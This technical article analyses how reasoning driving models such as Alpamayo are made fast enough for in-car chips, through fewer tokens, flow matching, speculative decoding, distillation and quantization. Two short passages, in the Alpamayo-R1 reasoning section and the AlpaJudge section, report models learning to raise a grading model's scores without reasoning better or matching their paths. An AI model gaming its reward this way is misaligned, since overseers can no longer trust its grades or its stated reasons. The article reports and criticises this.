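With ordinary tokens, the minimum prefill time is twice the 0.14 seconds available for the whole frame. Any of the other methods brings the minimum below 0.14 seconds, although real prefill usually takes longer. Below about 945 tokens, the minimum stops falling because reading the model's parameters from memory then takes longer than processing the tokens. For this backbone, cutting from 50 tokens per image to 8 therefore saves at most 29 milliseconds on Thor, and it probably increases the risk of missing a small object.

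Combining the methods doesn't always help. Flex mixes all the moments together, so a new frame changes every scene token and the encoder has to run again over the whole window. The three planes describe one moment at a time, so a car could keep the planes from earlier moments and process only 288 new tokens, but Ivanovic and colleagues left reuse across frames to future work. Even with reuse, prefill on Thor would take at least 60 milliseconds, and only a backbone with fewer parameters or fewer bits per parameter would lower that.

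## Shortening the reasoning and producing the path in a few steps

After a reasoning model processes its images, it still has to write its reasoning and produce a path. In the original Alpamayo 1.5, these two stages took 465 of the 717 milliseconds on a workstation card. Their time depends mostly on how many passes the model makes in sequence, as Xu and colleagues found for robot models. Developers therefore try to get more output from each pass or skip some passes.

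### Four ways to produce a path

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a path as 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature. A model that wrote these numbers like text, with one token for each, would need 128 tokens. On Jetson Thor, reading the parameters of Alpamayo 1.5's backbone takes at least 60 milliseconds per token, so writing the path would take at least 7.7 seconds, longer than the 6.4 seconds of driving it covers.

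Token-by-token output lets each number depend on the numbers before it. Developers can keep this advantage and shorten the output by training a separate network to compress a whole path into a few tokens. NVIDIA built a version that needs six tokens per path.

In parallel decoding, the model receives a placeholder for each part of the path and fills them all in during a single pass. The driving model Reasoning-VLA does this with learned "action queries" as the placeholders, according to *BLUE* (2026). However, no part of the output can depend on how the other parts turned out. If half the drivers in the training data passed a broken-down lorry on the left and half on the right, a network that learns to output a single path with the smallest average error will steer between the two routes and hit the lorry.

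Diffusion starts from noise and removes it over several passes, revising many values in each pass. With tokens, the process starts from a block in which every token is hidden. The model predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats until the block is complete. Flow matching is a similar method for continuous numbers that usually needs only a few passes.

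The table shows each method applied to a path of 128 numbers, with Alpamayo 1.5's parameters stored at 16 bits each. The times include only reading the parameters from Thor's memory.

| Method | Passes | Minimum time on Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token, one token per number | 128 | 7,690 ms |
| Token by token, six-token code | 6 | 360 ms |
| Diffusion over tokens, blocks of 32 | at least 4 | at least 240 ms |
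| Flow matching, eight steps | 8 | 135 ms |
| Parallel decoding | 1 | 60 ms |

Flow matching is faster than the six-token code, even though it needs more passes, because each pass runs only the action expert, which is less than a third the size of the backbone.

In *WAM-Diff2*, Zhu, Shang and colleagues (2026) converted an existing driving model with about 2 billion parameters from token-by-token output to diffusion. They trained it on blocks of 4 tokens, then 8, 16 and 32, because a model that has learned to predict only the next token does badly when it suddenly has to fill in 32. With blocks of 32, the model produced tokens 2.8 times as fast as before. This is well below the theoretical 32-fold gain because the model makes repeated passes over each block, which took as long as about 11 single tokens.

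Converting the model to use blocks of 16 lowered its planning score on NAVSIM, a test built on recorded driving, from 88.1 to 87.3, and its score on questions about driving scenes from 51.2 to 48.8. Zhu and colleagues report a total speed-up of 15.1 times, but this figure compares the new model running on optimised software with the old one running without it. The same software made the version with blocks of 4 about six times as fast, so it would probably have sped up the original model considerably too.

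### Flow matching and the path's two numbers

In training, the software takes the accelerations and curvatures of a recorded path, *a*, and a set of random numbers of the same size, *ε*. It picks a value *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*a*ₜ = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*.

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, *ε*, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded path, *a*. Moving in a straight line from the noise to the path requires a constant velocity of *a* − *ε*. The network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the value of *t* and the backbone's results.

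For example, if the recorded acceleration is −2 m/s² and the random starting value is 0.5, the mixture at *t* = 0.4 is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.5. The correct velocity is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and following it for the remaining 0.6 gives −0.5 + 0.6 × (−2.5) = −2, the recorded value.

On the road there is no recorded path to aim at, so the software moves from noise to a path in several steps. A single step would be enough if the network could predict which path the noise belonged to, but at the start any plausible path could follow from it, so the first velocity is roughly an average over those paths. As the values move, they fit fewer paths, and the velocity turns towards one of them. Flow matching can therefore produce a path on either side of the lorry, depending on the starting noise. Alpamayo-R1 takes ten steps by default and took five in NVIDIA's timing test.

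The software then converts the accelerations and curvatures into positions. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, speed *v*, heading *θ*, acceleration *a* and curvature *κ*, the next values are

*v*′ = *v* + 0.1·*a*

*θ*′ = *θ* + 0.1·*κ*·*v* + 0.005·*κ*·*a*

*x*′ = *x* + 0.05·(*v* cos *θ* + *v*′ cos *θ*′),

and the sideways position *y* follows the same rule with sines. A car at 50 km/h in a bend with a radius of 100 metres turns by about 0.8 degrees in each step.

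NVIDIA's researchers first trained their model to output positions directly. Recorded positions contain sensor noise, which often made training less stable, and the car's controllers smooth the path afterwards anyway. A path computed from accelerations and curvatures cannot jump sideways, whatever numbers the network produces. But errors add up. An acceleration that is 0.1 m/s² too high throughout puts the car 2 metres too far along after 6.4 seconds. Replanning several times a second limits this error.

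NVIDIA's researchers timed flow matching and token-by-token output in the same model on the workstation card:

| Stage | Flow matching | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Prefill | 16.5 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Reasoning, 40 tokens | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Path | 8.75 ms (5 steps) | 222 ms (127 tokens) |

A flow-matching step and a token each took 1.75 milliseconds, so producing the path was 25 times faster only because it took 5 passes instead of 127. The card can read only about 3.1 gigabytes in 1.75 milliseconds, and Alpamayo 1.5's backbone takes up 4.1 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so the model in this test was probably much smaller. The ratio between the two methods should carry over to a larger model better than the times do.

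Flow matching was only 1.16 times as fast as the six-token code, but it drove better in a comparison of two models of the same size trained on the same data. The error of the best of six paths was 0.644 metres with flow matching and 0.681 with the code, and 97 per cent of paths kept acceleration within a comfortable range, compared with 44 per cent. In simulation, the car covered an average of 1.27 kilometres between incidents for which it was responsible, compared with 0.59. The margins of error were wide (0.34 and 0.17 kilometres), but too small to explain the whole gap. A team that already has a compact code would therefore switch to flow matching more for better paths than for lower latency.

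### Skipping the middle steps

Halving the number of flow-matching steps roughly halves the time needed to generate the path, and the simplest way is to take four equal steps instead of eight. In FlashDrive, Li et al. argue that this removes computation in the wrong places.

Across 200 inputs from 10 clips, the velocities that Alpamayo 1.5's action expert computed changed sharply from one step to the next at the start and the end, but stayed almost the same in the middle. The proposed explanation is that the early steps settle the broad shape of the path, such as the lane or the direction of a turn, the middle steps only refine a path that is already largely fixed, and the last steps fit it to the road and to what a car can physically do.

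With four equal steps, the first velocity, which the network computes from pure noise, would carry the values a quarter of the way instead of an eighth. FlashDrive keeps all eight steps but computes a new velocity for only four of them, at the beginning and the end, and reuses the latest one in the middle. This cut the time for the path from 113.9 to 47.6 milliseconds on the workstation card. On Thor, it would lower the minimum time from 135 to 67 milliseconds.

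The effect on accuracy was mixed. The error of a single path fell from 1.67 to 1.54 metres, but the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.77 to 0.81 metres. This may be because the six paths became more alike, which would help a car that follows the model's only path but hurt a planner that chooses among several.

Equal steps are not always harmful. NVIDIA's researchers cut Alpamayo-R1 from ten equal steps to five and reported a negligible loss. How far a developer can take either method depends on the model. The best-of-six error is the figure to check, because the error of a single path can fall while the set of paths gets worse.

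### Drafting the reasoning with a small model

Alpamayo is designed to produce short reasoning. Each training text contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a fixed list, along with only those causes that a camera could already have recorded. A typical text might describe the car as moving right to avoid construction barriers. The texts average about 16 tokens.

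Speculative decoding speeds up text generation without changing the text. A small model drafts a block of tokens, and the large model checks the whole block in one pass. Checking eight tokens requires reading the large model's parameters only once, so it takes far less time than generating them one by one.

Suppose the small model drafts "keep lane and slow for the parked truck", with one token per word. The large model, from the same beginning, would have written "keep lane and slow for the crossing pedestrian". The software accepts the six words that match, adds the large model's own next word, "crossing", and discards the rest of the draft, so one pass of the large model produces seven tokens. The small model then drafts a new block. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the final text is exactly what it would have written alone.

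The gain is roughly

speed-up ≈ *L*/(1 + *c*),

where *L* is the average number of tokens added per round and *c* is the cost of drafting a block as a fraction of one pass through the large model. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* compares two kinds of small model on Alpamayo-R1. One drafts a token at a time. It added 7.3 tokens per round, but drafting cost about 0.7 of a pass. The other drafts a whole block at once by diffusion, and although it added only 5.2 tokens, drafting cost 0.18 of a pass. By the formula, the two come out almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.4 times the original speed.

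These speeds are calculated, but Li and colleagues measured actual decoding times with a two-layer drafter that proposes eight tokens at once. The main model accepted an average of 5.6 tokens per round, which cut decoding from 170.6 to 58.2 milliseconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. At that rate, 16 tokens need about three rounds of roughly 19 milliseconds each, compared with 11 for an ordinary pass. Drafting blocks of 16 tokens raised the number accepted to about 8, but the extra drafting and checking cancelled out the time saved. On Thor, three rounds with the full backbone would take at least 180 milliseconds, still more than the 140 available for the whole frame.

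This method suits driving text because the scene and the template leave few choices. The lane layout, nearby vehicles and the car's movement determine most of what the text can contain, and a decision to change lanes makes the next few words predictable. In an open conversation, a small model would predict the wrong words much more often.

A drafter also has to attend to the right part of the input. Image tokens make up about 96 per cent of Alpamayo-R1's input, but the next routine word depends mostly on the car's recent movement and the text so far. When the diffusion drafter used the large model's three-dimensional scheme for numbering image positions, 85 per cent of its attention went to the images. When positions were simply numbered in order, that share fell to 71 per cent and the number of tokens per round rose from 4.5 to 5.2.

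The large model rejects drafted words most often around the verb that states the decision, such as "slowing" or "yielding". In a typical 17-token text, it accepted about 80 per cent of the first few words but only about half of those around the verb. Unusual scenes are likely to cause more rejections than routine ones, and so slower answers. If the large model rejected every draft, each round would add only one token and take 18 per cent longer than an ordinary decoding step. Speculative decoding therefore lowers average latency but slightly raises worst-case latency, which is what matters for a deadline.

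The method is harder to apply to tokens that represent movement. *VSpark* (2026), a paper on robot models, explains that many different tokens can represent nearly the same motion, so a draft that is almost right still fails an exact check. Some earlier methods accept tokens that are close enough, which is faster but no longer guarantees that the output is unchanged. This is less of a problem for words in a fixed template, and a path produced by flow matching doesn't need drafting.

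### Writing separate parts of the text at once

Some driving models write much longer reasoning. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning that runs to 300 to 500 tokens and follows a form, with fields for weather, lanes, traffic lights, important objects and so on. Many fields don't depend on each other. For example, the weather doesn't affect what is written on a sign, but the summary of traffic rules has to come after both the signs and the lights.

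Gu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, represent these dependencies as a graph. In each pass, the model writes one token for every field whose prerequisites are complete. The number of passes equals the length of the longest chain of dependent fields instead of the length of the whole text. The table shows results on an A100 data-centre chip for a small model (0.5 billion parameters) that produces its path by flow matching.

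| Reasoning | Time for reasoning | Total time | Average path error over 6.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 s | 4.02 m |
| One token at a time | 7.98 s | 8.26 s | 2.23 m |
| Fields in parallel | 2.43 s | 2.69 s | 2.78 m |

The parallel version is more than three times as fast, but still eight times slower than leaving the reasoning out. Part of the remaining time is probably avoidable. The model needed at least 16 milliseconds per token, although an A100 can read its parameters, about a gigabyte, in under a millisecond.

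Reasoning improves accuracy a lot here, but the gain shrinks as the model grows. For a model with 3 billion parameters that produces paths token by token, the error over 6.4 seconds was 1.97 metres without reasoning, 2.05 with ordinary reasoning and 1.91 with parallel reasoning. Reasoning still helped over the first three seconds, where the error was 0.62 metres without it, 0.51 with ordinary reasoning and 0.48 with parallel reasoning. A larger model may already get from the images most of what the long text would have added.

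Another option is to reason without words. Models such as *LaST-VLA* (2026) carry out the intermediate steps in the network's internal vectors, each of which can hold more information than a word. This takes less time than generating text, but it leaves engineers no written reasoning to read after a mistake.

### Reasoning only when needed

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that most frames of a drive don't need much reasoning. Several teams have therefore trained models to choose between producing a path directly and reasoning first. AutoVLA's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to discourage reasoning in simple scenes. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) lists AutoVLA's latency as 9.31 seconds when it wrote its path as text, 3.95 seconds when it used special tokens for movements, and 1.31 seconds after reinforcement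 learning. AdaThinkDrive's similar training encourages reasoning only when it leads to a better path.

A model that reasons longer whenever a scene looks difficult could brake too late when the scene is also urgent. *CAR-VLA* (2026) therefore separates a scene's complexity from its risk.

In *SAGE-Drive*, Rong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how often reasoning helps. They ran the same 4-billion-parameter model on 1,497 recorded scenes, with and without reasoning, and measured how far each path lay from the human driver's path. Reasoning brought the path closer in 53.5 per cent of scenes and moved it further away in 46.5 per cent. In the 225 scenes held back for the final test, the average error was 1.528 metres without reasoning and 1.514 metres with it.

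They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict from the direct path and the sensor data how much reasoning would help, and used reasoning only in the fifth of scenes where it was predicted to help most. This achieved 64 per cent of the small gain from reasoning, and using reasoning in 35 per cent of scenes achieved about 95 per cent. Choosing a fifth of the scenes at random gave an error only 6 millimetres higher than choosing them with the trained model.

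One of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on whether it's possible to predict when reasoning will help. They took three frames from each clip and found that the benefit of reasoning was no more consistent within a clip than chance. If reasoning helped because a scene was hard, neighbouring frames should mostly agree. Much of the variation may come from small random differences between the paths produced with and without reasoning. The selection method also ranks all test scenes against each other, which a moving car can't do because it hasn't seen the later ones yet. A car would need a fixed threshold, and the share of frames with reasoning would then rise and fall with the traffic.

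Selective reasoning shortens the average response more than the slowest one. If a model takes *T* to produce a path directly, *R* to reason, and reasons in a share *p* of frames, then

average latency = *T* + *p*·*R*, and worst latency = *T* + *R*.

In NVIDIA's timings for Alpamayo-R1, *T* is 29 milliseconds and *R* is 70. Reasoning in one frame out of five would average 43 milliseconds per frame, but the frames with reasoning would still take 99. The computer has to be fast enough for those frames, so selective reasoning saves energy and frees computing time for other tasks but doesn't let the developer use a slower chip.

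### What Alpamayo-R1 gains from reasoning

Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately and left the road 35 per cent less often than a model that NVIDIA trained on the same clips to output only a path. A third version named the manoeuvres, such as slowing gently or turning the wheel left, but gave no reasons. The table shows the error of the best of six paths over six seconds.

| Test scenes | Model size | Path only | Manoeuvres named | Reasoning |
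|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Typical, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Typical, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Hard, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

Reasoning gave the lowest error in every row, with gains from under 2 per cent to the reported 12 per cent. In the hard scenes, naming the manoeuvres gave about half of the improvement. A developer short of time could start there and add the reasons only if they reduce the error enough to justify the extra tokens.

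The 35 per cent is the fall in the off-road rate, from 17 to 11 per cent, across 75 difficult simulated scenarios. That is a difference of about four or five scenarios, somewhat more than the stated margins of 3 and 2 percentage points. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of less than one scenario that could easily be due to chance. The distance driven between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but excluding close encounters that were not the car's fault, it was almost unchanged, at 0.86 and 0.87. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car, so the test provides little evidence of how well the car negotiates with other drivers.

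Reasoning text can also sound right without affecting the path. When NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward only the quality of the reasoning, a grading model's scores for the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which the text matched the path fell from 62 to 53 per cent, and the average path error grew from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. After they added a reward for matching, the share rose to 85 per cent and the error fell to 1.92 metres. Reasoning is worth the time it takes only if the path follows from it, which a developer can check by comparing the stated decision with the car's movement.

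The accuracy figures also leave out the effect of delay, because a comparison with recorded driving starts every model from the same moment, however long it takes to answer. Reasoning added 70 milliseconds in NVIDIA's timing test, and a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. That metre hardly matters when construction barriers are 50 metres ahead, but if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it uses up about a sixth of the 6.2 metres the car can travel before it must brake.

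## Making a model small enough for the car

Even with fewer tokens and fewer passes, each pass through Alpamayo 1.5's backbone takes at least 60 milliseconds on Thor. Developers can shorten each pass by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". They can also quantize the model, storing the same parameters in fewer bits, or start with a compact network. Several models meant for cars combine these methods.

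### What a student copies from its teacher

Waymo says its teacher models are too big to make real-time decisions in a car, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud, so it trains smaller student models for both jobs. The student in the car has the same structure as the large model, which Waymo says makes the most of distillation, presumably because engineers can match each part with its counterpart. A separate layer of software checks the student's paths. Waymo's account contains no sizes, latencies or scores, so outsiders can't tell how much driving quality the students lose.

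A small network could also learn directly from recordings of human drivers, but a recording contains only one answer per scene. If the recorded text continues with "slow", training on it treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give "slow" a probability of 60 per cent, "stop" 30 per cent and "accelerate" almost none, so the student also learns that stopping would have been reasonable.

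Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RT-VLA*, distilled SimLingo, a camera-only driving model that can comment on its driving in words. Their student copies four things:

- the vectors that the teacher's vision encoder computes from the camera image
- the internal vectors from which the teacher computes its path
- the path itself
- the teacher's probabilities for each next word of the commentary

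The two models' internal vectors differ in length and number. A small learned layer therefore converts each student vector to the teacher's length, and the software averages neighbouring teacher tokens until both lists are equally long. The student first learns to drive by reducing

λ₁·(error against the recorded path) + λ₂·(error against the image vectors) + λ₃·(error against the internal vectors) + λ₄·(error against the teacher's path),

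where the developers choose the weights λ. They then freeze the driving part and train a separate language part. For each word position, it reduces Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over all possible words, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree.

During this training the student always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own text, where one odd word can lead to another. In a last stage, the student therefore writes its own commentary, and after each word the teacher gives probabilities for the next one.

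The researchers tested the models on 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, using an A100 data-centre chip. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Another language model graded the commentary.

| Model | Output | Time per frame | Driving score | Commentary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (teacher) | path and text | 1,544 ms | 85.07 | 51.8 |
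| SimLingo-BASE | path only | 41 ms | 85.94 | – |
| RT-VLA | path and text | 196 ms | 85.19 | 50.9 |
| RT-VLA | path only | 34 ms | 85.19 | – |

The reported speed-up of 44.8 times compares a student that only drives with a teacher that also writes text. SimLingo-BASE, an earlier version without text, is already 37.6 times as fast as SimLingo, so the smaller network contributes only the remaining factor of 1.19. When both models write, the student is 7.9 times as fast, but it takes 196 milliseconds, which is still too long for one frame. The speed-up also depends on the baseline time, and AutoMoT reports 430 milliseconds for SimLingo on an RTX 5090.

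Distillation improved driving quality much more than speed. The same small network scored 34.05 when trained without the teacher and 85.17 when trained with it, which was 0.75 points below SimLingo-BASE.

These scores probably don't include the benefit of a faster answer. SimLingo needs 1.5 seconds per frame and scores almost the same as SimLingo-BASE, which would be surprising if the simulated traffic kept moving while the model computed. The researchers show one parking exit that RT-VLA had begun after 1.5 seconds and SimLingo only after 27.5, and they attribute the delay to the teacher's latency. But if latency often had such effects in the test, SimLingo's total score should have been far lower.

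RT-VLA also loses the connection between the text it generates and how it drives. Its fast mode generates no text, but engineers can run the language part on stored images after a crash. In one rear-end collision, the comments described following the vehicle ahead and then slowing down. Because the language part did not contribute to the path, this text is a plausible account of the scene but can't establish why the car failed to stop. The student can also inherit the teacher's mistakes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

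### Using the language model only in training

VERDI, from Feng and colleagues, uses a VLM only during training. The car runs VAD, an end-to-end network with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. In training, the VLM receives the camera images and the path the human driver took, and writes an explanation for each stage. It lists the lanes and objects for perception, and describes what other road users do for prediction and what the driver did for planning.

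A text encoder turns each explanation into a vector, and a small learned layer converts the output of the matching VAD stage into a vector of the same length. Training increases the cosine similarity of the two,

(*f*ₚ · *f*ₘ) / (|*f*ₚ| |*f*ₘ|),

where *f*ₚ comes from the driving network and *f*ₘ from the explanation. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Feng and colleagues give this term ten times the weight of the ordinary driving error, to bring the two to a similar size. After training, the car needs neither the VLM nor the text.

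On recorded drives, VERDI's paths were up to 11 per cent closer to the human driver's than those of end-to-end networks without such training. In HugSim, a simulator with 88 test scenes, its collision-avoidance rate was 10 per cent higher than plain VAD's, and it ran more than ten times as fast as Alpamayo.

The method transfers only what the VLM wrote about the training scenes. VERDI trained on 850 clips of about 20 seconds each, less than five hours of driving, so the student learns nothing from the VLM about situations missing from those clips, such as a burning car.

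The VLM also explains scenes with hindsight, because for prediction and planning it receives a later front image and the path the car actually drove. Some explanations may therefore mention things that no camera could have recorded at the time. Alpamayo-R1's training texts exclude such causes. VERDI could do the same by filtering its explanations.

### Fewer bits per number

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To store a group of parameters between −0.8 and 0.7, software can divide each one by a shared step of 0.1 and round to a whole number. A parameter of 0.234 becomes 2, and the chip later uses it as 0.2. Calibrated methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample inputs to choose scales or roundings that change the model's output less.

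Memory bandwidth limits decoding, so shrinking the parameters is enough to speed it up. Storing them in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts decoding time to about a quarter, even if the software converts them back to 16 bits just before multiplying. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up 1 gigabyte at 4 bits, which Thor can read in about 3.7 milliseconds.

| Backbone | Bits per parameter | Size | Minimum per token on Thor | 15 tokens after prefill |
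|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion parameters | 16 | 16.4 GB | 60 ms | 901 ms |
| 8.2 billion parameters | 4 | 4.1 GB | 15 ms | 225 ms |
| 2 billion parameters | 16 | 4 GB | 15 ms | 220 ms |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 | 1 GB | 3.7 ms | 55 ms |

Cutting the bits per parameter to a quarter saves about as much decoding time as cutting the number of parameters to a quarter. Neither change alone brings the time to decode 15 tokens below 140 milliseconds, but making both does, and leaves time for the other stages. Speculative decoding with the large backbone at 4 bits would also take less than 140 milliseconds, since three rounds need at least 45 milliseconds plus drafting.

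Smaller parameters alone do little to speed up prefill, because arithmetic limits its speed. If the software converts the parameters back to 16 bits, the multiplications take as long as before. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers faster, but only if both factors are in a low-precision format. The software therefore also has to round the activations, the numbers the network computes from its input. The combination of 4-bit parameters ("weights") and 8-bit activations is usually called W4A8.

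### FlashDrive's total speed-up

Li and colleagues applied W4A8 to Alpamayo 1.5's backbone after all their other changes. They kept the action expert at 16 bits because its continuous output is the most sensitive to rounding. The times are for one path on the workstation card.

| Stage | Original model | Before quantization | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 87 ms | 12.1 ms | 12.0 ms |
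| Prefill | 165 ms | 58.9 ms | 47.2 ms |
| Decoding | 272 ms | 57.5 ms | 45.3 ms |
| Trajectory | 193 ms | 47.5 ms | 46.9 ms |
| Total | 717 ms | 176.0 ms | 151.4 ms |

The whole model became 4.7 times as fast, saving 566 milliseconds. Quantization saved 25 milliseconds, better software saved 204, and reusing old frames, drafting the reasoning and skipping flow-matching steps together saved 337. Those last three changes mostly affect different stages, so their separate savings add up to nearly 337 milliseconds.

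Decoding time fell by only a fifth, although the parameters shrank to a quarter of their size. The workstation card needs just 9 milliseconds to read the full backbone, and other work took up much of each round. Reading takes a larger share of the time on Thor, so 4-bit parameters should save more there. Even so, at FlashDrive's 944 milliseconds on Thor, a car that sees 20 metres ahead and finishes each frame before starting the next would have to stay at or below about 28 km/h.

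Planners that choose among several paths gain more. With six paths, the time fell from 14.6 to 1.5 seconds on Thor and from 2.6 to 0.25 seconds on the workstation card. Memory use fell from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes, which leaves room for other software on a 32-gigabyte chip.

Quantization hardly changed the average path error, which was 0.850 metres before and 0.844 after for the best of six paths. The original model's error was 0.767 metres, so the increase came from the changes made before quantization.

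### What low precision did to robot arms

Quantizing a model, or storing its numbers in fewer bits, doesn't always make it faster. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, ran four robot models through more than 180,000 simulated tasks and timed them on an H100, on a smaller data-centre chip called the L4, and on Jetson Thor. Quantization cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but on the H100 every quantized version of π0.5 was slower than the 16-bit model on the same software. On Thor, the 4-bit versions took 1.13 to 1.93 times as long as the 16-bit ones. Only the L4 ran some quantized versions faster, by 4 to 14 per cent.

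This is because π0.5's backbone processes 968 tokens in one pass and writes no text, so arithmetic limits its speed, and unpacking the 4-bit numbers adds work. Memory does limit the action expert, which takes 63 per cent of the graphics chip's time, but the researchers left it at 16 bits, as existing methods do. Even if the quantized layers had taken no time, a 130-millisecond run would have become only 1.09 times as fast. Compiling the unquantized model made it 3.8 times as fast. Much of the sevenfold speed-up that Xu and colleagues measured for π0.5 on Thor therefore probably came from software.

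Alpamayo gains more from quantization because it generates reasoning text and because FlashDrive's software multiplies 8-bit numbers directly. A developer can find out beforehand where quantization will help by measuring which stages wait for memory, and then quantize those.

Bukhari and colleagues also tested whether robots running quantized models still did their tasks. They used the standard LIBERO tasks and then LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, wording or layout. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model at full precision.

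| Robot model | Method | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits, 8-bit activations | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, about 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, about 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |

Most 4-bit models seem unharmed on the standard tasks, which the robots almost always complete anyway. Some losses appear only when the scene changes, probably because a small rounding error can change a decision that was already close. QuantVLA and ActQuant, which were designed for robot models, did worse than plain rounding at 4 bits. UniVLA, the only one of the four models that generates its actions token by token, lost 1.5 to 4.3 points with every 4-bit method. It should also gain the most speed from 4-bit parameters. One robot model is weak evidence, but a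 driving model that reasons in words also generates its output token by token.

The usual accuracy check, which measures the error in a model's movements on recorded frames, didn't predict any of this. For π0.5, that error differed about twentyfold between plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ, but their success rates were the same. The check also didn't reveal that one AWQ version would crash when a single frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format. In a car, the same crash would have stopped the planner in traffic.

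Bukhari and colleagues calculate that tests on 200 robot tasks can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points, so FlashDrive's tests on 100 clips could easily miss a loss of the size shown in the table. A better check would run the 16-bit and quantized models on the same few thousand scenes, including some with glare, darkness or a slightly shifted camera.

### Alpamayo 2 Edge and XPeng's model for Orin-X

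NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model that is small from the start. It uses the 2-billion-parameter backbone of Cosmos 3 Edge, a compact reasoning model. According to Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, the finished backbone has about 2.45 billion parameters and the action expert 0.2 billion. The teacher model for Alpamayo 2 Edge is the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super.

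The teacher mainly contributes text. Alpamayo 2 Super wrote explanations for moments in recorded drives when the car changed what it was doing, because labelling every frame would have made the training data repetitive. The public training set has about 3.7 million of these explanations and 115,000 hours of video. For routine driving, the student learns to write a single marker instead of an explanation, then produce the path.

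Each plan uses 22 images from six cameras. The forward wide-angle and telephoto cameras supply five frames each, covering the past two seconds, and the four side and rear cameras supply three each, covering the past second. This gives the model more detail about the road ahead, but fewer frames of a cyclist approaching from behind.

According to NVIDIA's post, Thor takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to path. The figure comes from the post's automatically generated summary, which carries a notice to verify its contents, and it is unclear from the summary whether the range covers frames with written reasoning. The range is physically plausible. At 8 bits per parameter, the precision in NVIDIA's deployment recipe, Thor needs at least 9 milliseconds for each backbone pass and 7 for ten flow-matching steps. Even with three rounds of drafted reasoning, these minimum times total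 less than 40 milliseconds, which leaves most of the time for encoding, prefill and overhead.

With the model processing one frame at a time, at 190 milliseconds each, a car that sees 20 metres ahead could drive at about 48 km/h and still stop within that distance. That is close to the 50 km/h in the earlier example, but it assumes that no other software slows the chip and that no frame takes longer than 190 milliseconds.

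NVIDIA then trained the model by trial and error in simulation, which improved its driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without this step. Leiphone reports an average of 15 kilometres between at-fault collisions or road departures across 875 simulated scenes, each run three times. This simulated rate is useful for ranking models but doesn't transfer directly to the road.

Maintaining the quality of the reasoning was a separate problem. NVIDIA built a grading model, AlpaJudge, and tested it as a source of rewards for Alpamayo 2 Super. These rewards raised the model's grades by 10.2 per cent and its human ratings by 11.4 per cent. An alternative reward raised the grades by 13.4 per cent but the human ratings by only 1.8 per cent, so the model had largely learned to get higher grades without reasoning better. A student model trained on the resulting texts would copy that fault.

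XPeng had to fit its model to Orin-X, a chip already in its customers' cars. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports that an ordinary VLM with billions of parameters takes several seconds per run on that chip. XPeng distilled a smaller vision encoder from a larger one. Its convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels with little computation, compress the image before transformer layers relate its parts to one another. Learned queries extract the relevant information from seven cameras and several points in time. Mixed precision and XPeng's own software for running the model speed it up further.

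XPeng claims a speed-up of up to 40 times, enough to run the model in cars with two Orin-X chips. If the model originally took several seconds, like an ordinary VLM, it would now take roughly a tenth of a second. But Sia's report gives neither time, and the "up to 40 times" may apply to only one stage of the model. The claim suggests that old chips can run such models, but it doesn't establish how quickly the car responds.

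### A 68-million-parameter network without language

A driving network can be far smaller still if it doesn't process language. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, describes one with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1.5's 10.5 billion. It takes two front-camera images, one current and one a second old, along with the car's speed and sometimes points on the route ahead. It condenses the images into 64 tokens and produces a path by flow matching. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on eight H100s, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with the 80,000 hours NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 1.

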